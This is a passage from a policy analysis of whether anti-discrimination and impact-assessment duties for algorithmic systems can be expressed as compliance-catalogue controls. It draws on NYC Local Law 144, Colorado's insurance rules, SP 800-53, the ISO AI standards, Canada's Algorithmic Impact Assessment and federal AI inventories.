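Someone therefore has to choose which kind of unfairness matters most for a given decision. This is a policy choice, though a catalogue can record it as a parameter. The conflicts are smaller when groups have similar qualification rates. If the rates were 50% and 45%, for example, the perfect predictor would have a ratio of 0.90 and pass.

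A legislature could still adopt 0.80 as a bright line, much as it sets speed limits that are too low for some roads and too high for others. Employers would know whether they complied, and enforcement would be cheap. But this would be a new duty rather than an expression of existing discrimination law, under which the employer with the perfect predictor would probably win and the one with 20,000 applicants might lose.

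### What the legal test adds

*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) sets out, for algorithms, the three steps of a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. First, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job related and consistent with business necessity. If the defense succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's purpose equally well.

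The sample control covers only part of the first step, because a gap can have causes other than the software. If an employer advertises mainly where men will see the job, the women who apply may differ from the men in ways unrelated to the screening.

The later steps separate our cases better than any threshold. The employer with the perfect predictor has a strong justification, and any alternative would make more mistakes. The large employer would have to explain its three-point gap. It might manage this if the software tested skills the job needs, but probably not if the software favoured applicants with short commutes.

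Federal agencies have tried to turn part of the justification into a checklist. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer can support a selection test with a validation study, which checks whether the test measures or predicts ability to do the job. According to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, the Guidelines list 34 "essential" items for documenting one kind of study, 19 for another and 25 for a third. An assessor could check off all 34, but if the study found that scores predicted performance only slightly, someone would still have to decide whether that justified the gap.

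### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A search for less discriminatory alternatives often has a good chance of success. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that there are often many equally accurate ways to select people, some with more disparate impact than others. For example, two models might each be right about 850 of 1,000 past applicants but wrong about a different 150. If one had an impact ratio of 0.72 and the other 0.85, the employer could choose the second without losing accuracy.

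This search could be a control. Before using a model, the employer would train at least a set number of alternatives and compare them on data held out from training. It would then adopt the model with the highest ratio among those within a set tolerance of the most accurate, or record why it did not. An assessor could check the training logs and repeat some of the comparisons.

Such a control would be valuable because outsiders can rarely do the search themselves. A rejected applicant normally has neither the trained model nor much of its training data, and *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* notes that straightforward methods need one or the other.

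The hardest parameter to set is the tolerance. If one model is 85.0% accurate and another with a much better ratio is 84.6% accurate, the second makes four more mistakes per 1,000 applicants. Whether it serves the employer "equally well" may depend on whether the job is stacking shelves or flying aircraft. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) also finds the law unsettled. The applicant must show that the alternative exists, but lawyers disagree about what evidence is enough. The statute also refers to the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, when it was unclear.

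Searching for a less discriminatory alternative will rarely establish that none exists. An employer that has tested 20 models might find a less discriminatory one on the 21st try, or the best alternative might be a structured interview instead of another model. Even if an assessor confirms that the employer searched as much as the control required, a court may still find that it should have looked further.

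Title VII also limits how employers can close a gap. They can't adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better on it. The Supreme Court held this unlawful because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence to believe it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Our employer with 40 applicants in one group could face the same problem if it threw out its results to satisfy the control. Choosing between models before using them on any applicants is probably safer.

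### Tests that flatter the company

A company that sets its own parameters can often find a test that it passes, even if every calculation is correct.

Testing each stage of hiring separately can miss a disparity that builds up across stages. If the pass mark is 80% and women advance at 85% of the men's rate at each of three stages, every stage passes, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85³, or 61%, which fails. Testing only the whole process can also hide a problem, because recruiters may compensate for biased software by favouring women at interview. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory test at an earlier stage.

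It can also choose broad groups. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of four groups and selects 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women. Women overall and Black applicants overall each have a ratio of exactly 0.80, so the employer passes on both sex and race, even though the ratio for Black women is 0.60.

The company can also repeat the test and report only the best result. Suppose the true selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women, a ratio of 0.75. If the company drew 20 separate samples of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the best ratio would typically be about 0.84.

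A catalogue can prevent much of this. A regulator could specify which groups to compare and require tests of each stage and of the whole process. It could also make companies register their sample before they see any results. But testing every combination of groups at every stage again raises the risk that a tool fails by chance. With ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, even a fair tool would trigger at least one alarm about 40% of the time.

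### New York City's bias audits

*Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) puts part of the sample control into law. Since July 2023, employers in the city may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's rules require the audit to calculate selection-rate ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

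The law sets no threshold for the ratio and doesn't require employers to act on the result. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.30 could publish that figure and keep using the tool, though the employer might be liable under other laws. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, identifies this as a fault in the law's design.

The measure also has a weakness when tools score people instead of accepting or rejecting them. The rules then compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the top 20 are all men, the ratio is a perfect 1.0 even though an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

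Auditors also have a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether an audit covers the tool alone, the whole hiring process or some part of it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, built software to run these audits and still faced open questions about data, groups and metrics. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds criteria on governance and risk assessment to the calculation, because mathematics alone does not capture how bias affects people.

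For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A missing audit might therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. The paper calls this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which is true.

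Nearly all of the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have found reasons not to publish. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) had collected 116 public audits by early November 2024, and in *Auditing the Audits* they describe extensive difficulty finding the documents and extracting the figures.

The city has done little to check compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city's agency had found one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective"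 and criticised the handling of complaints. The Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

Most of these failures concern scope and enforcement, so they are weak evidence against testing selection rates. The lockout control would also fail if organisations could decide that it did not apply to them and nobody checked.

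Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment and required notices, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Illinois does not prescribe a test for discrimination, whereas New York's law requires a test but no particular result.

### Colorado's insurance rules

Colorado has tried to go further in insurance. Its Senate Bill 21-169 (2021) bars insurers from discriminating unfairly through outside consumer data, such as credit or shopping records, or through models that use such data. Discrimination is unfair if the data correlate with a protected characteristic, using them leads to disproportionately bad outcomes for that group, and the harm is out of proportion to the data's value for insurance. JD Supra's *Insurers Need to Do Their Homework* quotes the last condition as an outcome that "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying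 insurance practice". This condition allows something like a justification, which an insurer might be able to support with data on its losses and costs.

In September 2023, the state's Division of Insurance published a draft testing rule for life insurers. It would have required them to test whether they rejected Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants more often than white ones, or charged them more, after adjusting for factors such as age and tobacco use. A statistically significant gap of 5% or more would have triggered further tests to find which data contributed to it. This design avoids some of the sample control's problems because it considers both the statistical significance and the size of a gap, and treats a bad result as a reason to investigate. It is also stricter than the four-fifths rule. Approval rates of 90% and 84% pass that rule, with a ratio of 0.93, but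 could still have triggered further tests under the draft.

Insurers do not have to ask applicants about their race. Under the draft, as Locke Lord (2023) describes it, they would have estimated it from names and locations. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) warns that this introduces a significant error rate. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, the method assigns 20% of each to the other, and these errors are unrelated to the insurer's decisions. If the insurer approves 90% of one group and 83% of the other, the measured rates will be 88.6% and 84.4%. The measured gap is 4.2 points instead of 7, so the insurer would avoid further tests.

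The Division has never adopted the draft. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that the Division adopted a governance rule for life insurers in September 2023 and extended it to car and health insurers from October 2025. The rule requires documented principles, policies and controls. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), insurers must also remedy racial discrimination that they detect through "quantitative testing requirements established by the Division", but the Division has not yet established those requirements.

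Life insurers asked how they could report on tests that the Colorado Division of Insurance had not defined. The Division responded with *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, which now waives that part of the annual report. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the Division reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026, and the waiver lasts until the Division adopts testing rules. Five years after the law passed, insurers have to maintain a programme for detecting discrimination, but Colorado has not said what result would count as a problem.

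### Federal policy since 2025

The federal government has meanwhile been retreating from disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to reconsider cases based on it. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for programmes that receive federal funding, and the Education Department followed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

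For hiring, the most important step was the opinion that the Office of Legal Counsel issued on 9 June 2026. It finds the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race in order to avoid liability. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover practices that are likely to reflect intentional discrimination, and it would change each step of the test:

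- Applicants must show that the practice itself caused the gap.
- Employers need only show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and their selection procedures are presumptively job related.
- Applicants must prove that an alternative is equally effective, and it is not enough that its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable".

The presumption seems hard to reconcile with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job related. The National Women's Law Center (2026) also objects that liability has led employers to adopt more rigorous selection standards. But New Haven's decision to discard its exam results shows that the worry about pressure on employers has some basis. Under the opinion's reasoning, even choosing a less discriminatory model could be intentional discrimination if the employer did so to change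 the racial balance.

The DOJ opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. In SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, an employment lawyer calls it a significant shift in the government's position but not a change in the statute. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under federal and state law, according to *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* by Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein.

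The four-fifths rule is still in force as part of the Guidelines, but probably not for long. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal personnel office dropped the Guidelines from its own hiring rules on 31 July. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent its proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, reported that the Commission was aiming for a final rule in November, with effect from January 2027. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

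The data used in the tests may also become scarcer. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which larger employers give the race and sex of their workforce. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, advises its members to keep collecting applicant data because the Guidelines separately require those records.

These changes are a practical reason not to put a legal verdict in a catalogue. The large employer could have the same software, applicants and three-point gap in 2024 and 2026, and its selection rates would be equally accurate in both years. But under the Guidelines it might have needed a validation study to justify the gap, while under the opinion almost any plausible business reason would be enough.

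### A control that would work

The sample control wrongly treats a ratio below 0.80 as a violation. A better version would use both the ratio and z as triggers for an investigation, and would fix the groups, measure, stages and sample before each test. A named person with the authority to stop the software would examine the cause, the justification and the alternatives, and record a decision by a deadline. An assessor would pass or fail the employer on whether it had followed these steps.

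In our cases, the employer with 40 applicants in one group would probably collect more data before changing anything. The one with 20,000 would have to explain why 300 fewer people advanced. The one with the perfect predictor would have to check whether its record of who is qualified is biased.

| Part of the duty | Can it be a control? | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data and calculating rates | Yes | Little, if applicants report their own group |
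| Groups, measure and thresholds | Yes, as parameters | Which errors and gaps matter most |
| Searching for alternatives | Yes, up to a stated effort | Whether the search was wide enough, and whether an alternative works equally well |
| Justifying a gap | Only the records and validation studies | Whether the justification is good enough |
| Closing a gap | Only the review and the deadline | Whether the proposed change is itself lawful |

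## Whether an impact assessment keeps its purpose as a catalogue entry

An impact assessment should be easier to catalogue than freedom from discrimination, because it is an activity that produces a dated document. SP 800-53 already has a control for one kind, the privacy impact assessment. But an impact assessment is meant to influence a decision, and an assessor can confirm that the document exists without learning whether anyone used it.

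### The privacy assessment in SP 800-53

The control is RA-8, in the risk assessment family. The myctrl.tools page *RA-8 Privacy Impact Assessments* reproduces NIST's wording, which requires an organisation to "conduct privacy impact assessments" before it develops or buys technology that processes personal data. The organisation must also do so before it starts collecting data that would let someone contact a particular individual, if it asks ten or more people outside the federal government the same questions.

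These triggers closely follow the E-Government Act of 2002, which requires federal agencies to write such assessments. A legal duty to assess impacts has therefore already become a control, which is a point in favour of the single catalogue.

However, RA-8 is much shorter than the duty because it omits the Act's requirements for content, review and publication. Under the Act, an assessment must address matters such as why the agency wants the information, with whom it will share it and what chance people have to consent. The agency's chief information officer or an equivalent official must review the assessment, and the agency must publish it if practicable.

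NIST's discussion of the control is more demanding than the control itself. NIST calls the assessment a "living document" that organisations update when risks change. It expects the senior privacy official to work on it with programme managers, engineers and lawyers, and the assessment to be detailed enough to show that the organisation "fully considered privacy". But these expectations are not requirements, because a discussion explains a control without adding to it.

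To check RA-8, an assessor has to establish that the organisation conducted the assessment on time. An agency that signed a contract for new software in March and wrote the assessment in June fails, however good the document is. The check is useful because an assessment written after the purchase can hardly influence it.

An assessor can also fail a very poor impact assessment. The control's discussion defines a privacy impact assessment as an analysis that determines privacy risks and evaluates ways to reduce them. If the document identifies no risks and doesn't explain why, the assessor could reasonably conclude that the agency has not conducted an assessment. But if it covers several minor risks and misses the most serious one, the control's wording gives the assessor little basis for failing it.

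NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), which announced the draft procedures, says that control assessments are "not about checklists" or "simple pass/fail results". An assessor could take this as encouragement to criticise a weak analysis, but the agency being assessed could reply that it had done everything the control required.

A more detailed catalogue can restore some of what RA-8 leaves out. Unified Compliance's commercial catalogue has separate entries for including the intended use of the information, who will receive it and the opportunities to consent. An assessor can easily fail a document that omits one of these, but an agency can pass by writing a perfunctory paragraph on each.

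### Colorado's required contents and the ISO standards

ISO/IEC 42001, whose text appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), goes further than RA-8 by requiring an organisation to determine how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. An organisation seeking certification must meet this requirement because it is in the main body of the standard, whereas it may exclude controls in the annex if it justifies doing so.

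A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance on how to carry out and document the assessment but sets no requirements.

The table compares all three with the contents that Colorado's 2024 Act required. "Suggested" means that the guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 mentions an item without requiring it.

| The 2024 Act | RA-8 | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 42005 |
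|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, uses, context and benefits | Not listed | Uses and context required; benefits suggested | Covered |
| Risk of algorithmic discrimination, and steps to reduce it | Not listed | Effects on individuals and groups required; fairness suggested | Covers harms and measures to address them |
| Input data, outputs and data for customisation | Not listed; the discussion covers personal data | Separate controls on data | Covers data and its quality |
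| Performance metrics and known limitations | Not listed | Separate control on testing; predictable failures suggested | Covers models and system failures |
| Transparency measures | Not listed | Suggested; also a separate control on information for users | No section of its own |
| Monitoring after deployment | Not listed; the discussion calls for updates | Separate control on monitoring | Covers monitoring and review |
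| New assessment every year, and within 90 days after certain modifications | No interval | At planned intervals, or when significant changes are proposed | Organisation sets the interval; reassessment before a change |

A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would have had much of the material for Colorado's assessment, though spread over several documents. The right label for the link is "intersects". The ISO assessment covers effects on society and foreseeable misuse, which Colorado's list did not mention, but it does not have to analyse the risk of unlawful discrimination. Its guidance does ask organisations to consider the needs of groups such as children, older people and workers, so an auditor might object if a lender ignored older applicants. The lender could reply that the standard lets it choose which areas of impact to assess.

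The ISO standards are better than Colorado's law on when to reassess a modified system. The law let a company complete the new assessment up to 90 days after the modified system became available, by which time the system might already have rejected thousands of people. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 recommended completing the assessment before making the change, when the company can still cancel it.

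ISO/IEC 42001 also connects the assessment to a decision, which RA-8 does not. The organisation must consider the findings in its risk assessment, plan how to treat the risks, and get designated managers to approve the plan and accept any remaining risk. If a lender's assessment found that its model rejected older applicants more often, a manager would have to approve going ahead. But the lender sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a manager could approve a large difference in rejection rates and the lender would still conform to the standard.

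Crosswalks that list matches without explaining them hide these differences. Open Security Architecture's *PL-05 Privacy Impact Assessment* covers an older version of the privacy control, a single sentence requiring an assessment that follows White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) policy. The site links this sentence to all four ISO/IEC 42001 controls on impact assessment, including the one on societal effects, although an agency's privacy assessment might not cover those effects at all. NIST links the ISO clause on performing impact assessments to a passage in its AI framework about periodically reviewing the risk-management process, but an organisation could review that process every year without assessing any system's impact.

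### Two departments under one law

The E-Government Act has applied to all federal agencies for more than twenty years, so its results are a good guide to what requiring written assessments achieves. In 2008, the legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared two departments that were both considering chips that can be scanned wirelessly.

The State Department proposed putting RFID chips in passports. Its privacy assessment was seven paragraphs long, filling a page and a half, and did not discuss the technical aspects of the programme, so it could not properly examine the obvious risk that a stranger with a reader could pick up a traveller's details. The department added shielding and an access code after heavy public criticism of its proposed rule.

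The Department of Homeland Security considered the chips for its border programme and examined their effects on privacy much more thoroughly than the State Department did. The two departments' assessments of other technologies differed too. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told the Senate that Homeland Security's assessments ran to 25 to 35 pages, while most of the State Department's had one or two (CDT, 2008). The group had complained to the Secretary of State in May 2007 and never received a reply. Length is a crude measure of quality, because a long document can be mostly standard text, but two pages leave little room to analyse a national passport system.

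Privacy was secondary to both departments' main missions. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the different results to the departments' internal structure, culture and staff, as well as to outside oversight, interest groups and professional expertise. According to the House Judiciary Committee, Homeland Security's privacy office was the first that Congress had created by statute in a federal agency. By law, its head had to ensure that the department's technologies did not erode privacy. The office assessed technologies, programmes and proposed rules (DHS Privacy Office, 2008), so people whose main job was privacy could tell the staff designing a system about problems.

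The comparison shows that the same legal duty can produce very different analysis, but two departments are too few to show which of these factors mattered most. A catalogue could copy part of Homeland Security's structure. For example, control PM-19 in SP 800-53 calls for a senior privacy official with authority and resources. An assessor can check the official's appointment and budget, but will find it harder to judge whether programme managers listen to the official.

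Later audits found more basic problems. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General (2008) reported that the department's IT privacy policy, which staff used to decide when they needed an assessment, was out of date. The department's chief information officer agreed with all of the office's recommendations. An assessor using a catalogue is well placed to find this sort of fault.

Some agencies have made privacy assessments part of their security work. According to CMS's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)*, a security officer at the federal Medicare agency leads the assessment with help from privacy specialists, and completes a questionnaire in the software that the agency uses to track its security controls. Keeping the questionnaire there makes the assessment hard to forget, but may also encourage staff to treat it as another security form. The security officer may also know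 little about the patients whose records are in the agency's databases.

The instructions agencies receive can also be incomplete, so an agency could follow them closely and still miss a risk that experts already know about. In March 2026, GAO (2026) checked OMB's AI guidance against ten privacy challenges that experts had identified. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* reported that the guidance did not fully address them.

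### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government has taken the catalogue approach further by turning the assessment into a score. Departments must complete its Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The score puts a system in one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact, and departments have more duties at higher levels.

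The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and their topics include the data, the algorithm and the effects on people's rights. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points and cover consultation, data quality, fair procedures and privacy.

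If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

Suppose a benefits system has 48 risk points. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, the department needs 62 mitigation points for the deduction.

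| | With 61 mitigation points | With 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mitigation points | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Deduction | None | 7.2 points |
| Final score | 48 | 40.8 |
| Percentage of 169 | 28.4% | 24.1% |
| Level | II | I |

One mitigation point changes the level and therefore the duties. Two published assessments, completed under earlier versions of the scoring, show how duties differ between levels. Canada's immigration department had to consult at least one outside or qualified expert on a Level II immigration system and publish the review or a plain-language summary (IRCC, 2023). The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists no requirement for peer review or notice for a Level I system that helps prioritise claims.

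The deduction can also lower the level at the other boundaries. It moves a risk score between about 87 and 99 from Level III to Level II, and one between about 129 and 149 from Level IV to Level III. The level affects the type of peer review and how much people must be involved in decisions.

This design has some justification, since a system with good safeguards is probably less dangerous than one without them, and the deduction gives departments a reason to add safeguards early. But the points are interchangeable, so good privacy measures can compensate for failing to consult the people affected. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, and a department that earned none of them could still reach 87% by collecting the other 67.

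Because of how the questions are weighted, the level also depends heavily on features of the project other than what it may do to people. The 20 questions on impact are worth 52 points, fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and the lowest score elsewhere would have 52 points, or 31%, which is only Level II. Such a system is unlikely, because serious effects usually come with other risks.

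The instructions for missing information are more worrying. A department that does not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on risk questions, a department that has not found out how its system works for disabled applicants could get a lower score than one that has looked and found a problem.

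Departments must complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, when they can replace unknown answers. According to the online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, they can also try it as often as they like. Repeated attempts can help a team improve its design, but they can also help the team find which answers would move the project into a lower impact level.

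Canada has a stronger publication rule, which requires departments to release the final results. Outsiders can then compare a department's answers with what they know about the system. The scores are weaker evidence of quality, because departments answer the questions themselves and a high mitigation score shows only that they report many safeguards. The immigration department scored 52 for risk and 35 for mitigation, but it states in its assessment that it may keep the system's rules secret to protect the integrity of the immigration system. A reader could learn that the department monitors for bias but be unable to check the rules for bias.

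The questions and scoring have also changed over time (World Privacy Forum, 2024), and the government's team calls the tool a work in progress. Revision is sensible, but it means scores from different years may not be comparable.

### AI assessments alongside security authorisations

American federal agencies now do both control assessments and impact assessments. A senior official authorises a federal system before it goes into operation, based on an assessment of its SP 800-53 controls. Separately, in memorandum M-25-21, OMB directs agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning uses that could significantly affect people. These practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put them in place or stop using the AI.

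OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires agencies to publish most of their AI uses in an annual inventory and report any waivers. After the deadline, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compared these inventories with what agencies told its reporters.

| Agency | What FedScoop found in April 2026 |
|---|---|
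| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or returned them to an earlier stage |
| Labor | Reported full compliance for its one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed monitoring in progress and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; listed no appeal process for the other two |
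| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use; had not met all the requirements for another |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce and Transportation | Had not published updated inventories |

Some agencies changed their use of AI. Veterans Affairs is the most encouraging example because it withdrew four systems. Labor also said it had paused or stopped any use that fell short of federal standards. It is unclear whether these agencies had found a risk of harm or had simply not finished the paperwork in time.

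Other agencies stopped classifying some systems as high-impact. Energy may well be right that a general office assistant is not high-impact, since most people use it to draft emails and summarise documents. But the agency makes this decision itself, and the decision removes the duty to do an impact assessment along with all the other duties for high-impact systems. Employers in New York can similarly decide that the bias-audit law does not cover their software.

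Security authorisation is less vulnerable to this problem because it applies to a system whatever its purpose, whereas the AI rules depend on how an agency uses the system. With identical security settings, the same assistant could be harmless when it drafts a newsletter and high-impact when it ranks applicants for a benefit. An agency that relied on its security authorisation to find high-impact uses could miss the ranking of applicants.

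The two processes could still share evidence, such as records of access, data sources and system changes.

FedScoop could spot the discrepancy in NASA's account because the inventory was public. The assessments themselves can be harder to obtain. According to FedScoop, Labor keeps its impact assessment form in a "secure repository", so the public can learn that the department has completed an assessment but cannot judge its quality. The same is true of the 90 complete entries at Veterans Affairs if readers cannot see the analysis behind them.

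The short deadline does little to excuse the gaps. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that agencies had been working on such practices since March 2024, when the previous administration issued a similar memorandum. He expects waivers to become more common and thinks they are worth watching. The Department of Energy had already waived the independent review of one system at Los Alamos, even though it did not classify that system as high-impact.

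### Better decisions and public knowledge

Selbst (2021) distinguishes two aims of impact assessment in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. One is to make a company consider social effects early enough to change the design. The other is to document what the company decided and why, so that others can hold it accountable and legislators can learn what future rules should cover.

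Suppose a lender discovers that a model it plans to buy rejects older applicants more often. This can improve the lender's decision only if it can still choose another model. For the documentation to be useful, a regulator or researcher must be able to read later what the lender knew, even if the lender bought the model anyway.

Selbst thinks early consideration of social effects will be hard to achieve at first, because companies want to make a profit and avoid liability. Selbst also argues that companies will inevitably have some discretion and that regulators will need their cooperation, because much of the expertise and information an assessment needs exists only inside the companies. Documentation is less demanding, since even incomplete records from many companies could help a regulator see which problems recur.

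A catalogue could make impact assessments far easier for a regulator to compare by having lenders describe their testing under the same headings rather than in free-form essays. Selbst recommends fitting the requirements to the way developers work and asking for information at "pause points" in development. A control could name those points, such as choosing a model and deciding to launch.

In current catalogues, though, informing the public is the aim an impact assessment is most likely to lose. Controls produce evidence for an assessor, who usually reports to the organisation or its customers. RA-8 does not require publication, and ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation decide who may see the results. Colorado's 2024 Act let the Attorney General demand a company's assessments, which would have helped with enforcement but would not have given researchers or rejected applicants the same access.

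This is fairly easy to fix. A law could require companies to send the full assessment to a regulator and publish a summary, and a control could set a deadline for each. An assessor could check in minutes whether a company had met both deadlines. Companies might write more cautiously if they expected the public to read what they wrote, and some would withhold details as trade secrets, much as Canada's immigration department withholds its rules. The full version would therefore matter more to a regulator than the summary, but outsiders could at least use the summary to work out what to ask about.

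It is harder for a catalogue to ensure that an assessment leads to better decisions. A catalogue can require a lender to finish the assessment before signing a contract and to show the assessment to someone who can refuse the purchase. These requirements would have exposed a company that wrote its assessment after launch. They would do less about an organisation like the State Department, which completed its assessment but barely examined the technology. Homeland Security did better largely because it had people with the expertise and standing to ask awkward questions.

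An assessor can look for signs of this. Canada's practice of assessing a system at the design stage and again before production would help, because the assessor could check what changed between the two versions. If nothing had changed in any of a lender's last twenty projects, the assessor should interview the staff who wrote the assessments.
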